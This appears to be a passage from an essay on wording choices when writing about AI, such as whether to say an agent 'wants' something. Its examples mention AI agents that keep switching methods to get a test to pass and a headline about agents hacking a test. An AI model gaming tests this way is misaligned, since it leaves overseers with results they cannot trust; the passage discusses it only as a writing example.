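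In other cases, the careful wording loses information. "The mechanisms behind them" is vaguer than "how they think and make the decisions they do" because it leaves out that the puzzle is how a model arrives at one answer and not another. A writer could keep that information by saying that nobody fully understands why a model produces the output it does.

Avoiding "want" altogether can also hide what an agent is likely to do next. Readers told that an agent wants a pass will expect it to try another method if its current one is blocked. A list of its past actions doesn't tell them that, and they could mistake those actions for unrelated faults. When an agent does change its methods to reach the same result, "it wants a pass" is the more useful description, provided the writer explains once that this describes the agent's behavior and that nobody knows whether it feels anything.

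That explanation takes a sentence, which fits in an article but not in a headline. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that a headline's choice of verb may not much affect what readers conclude, at least in the short run, so the main reason to choose it carefully is accuracy. "Agents tried to pass test by hacking" is about as short as "Agents wanted to pass test", and few readers will take "tried" to mean that the agents longed for anything.
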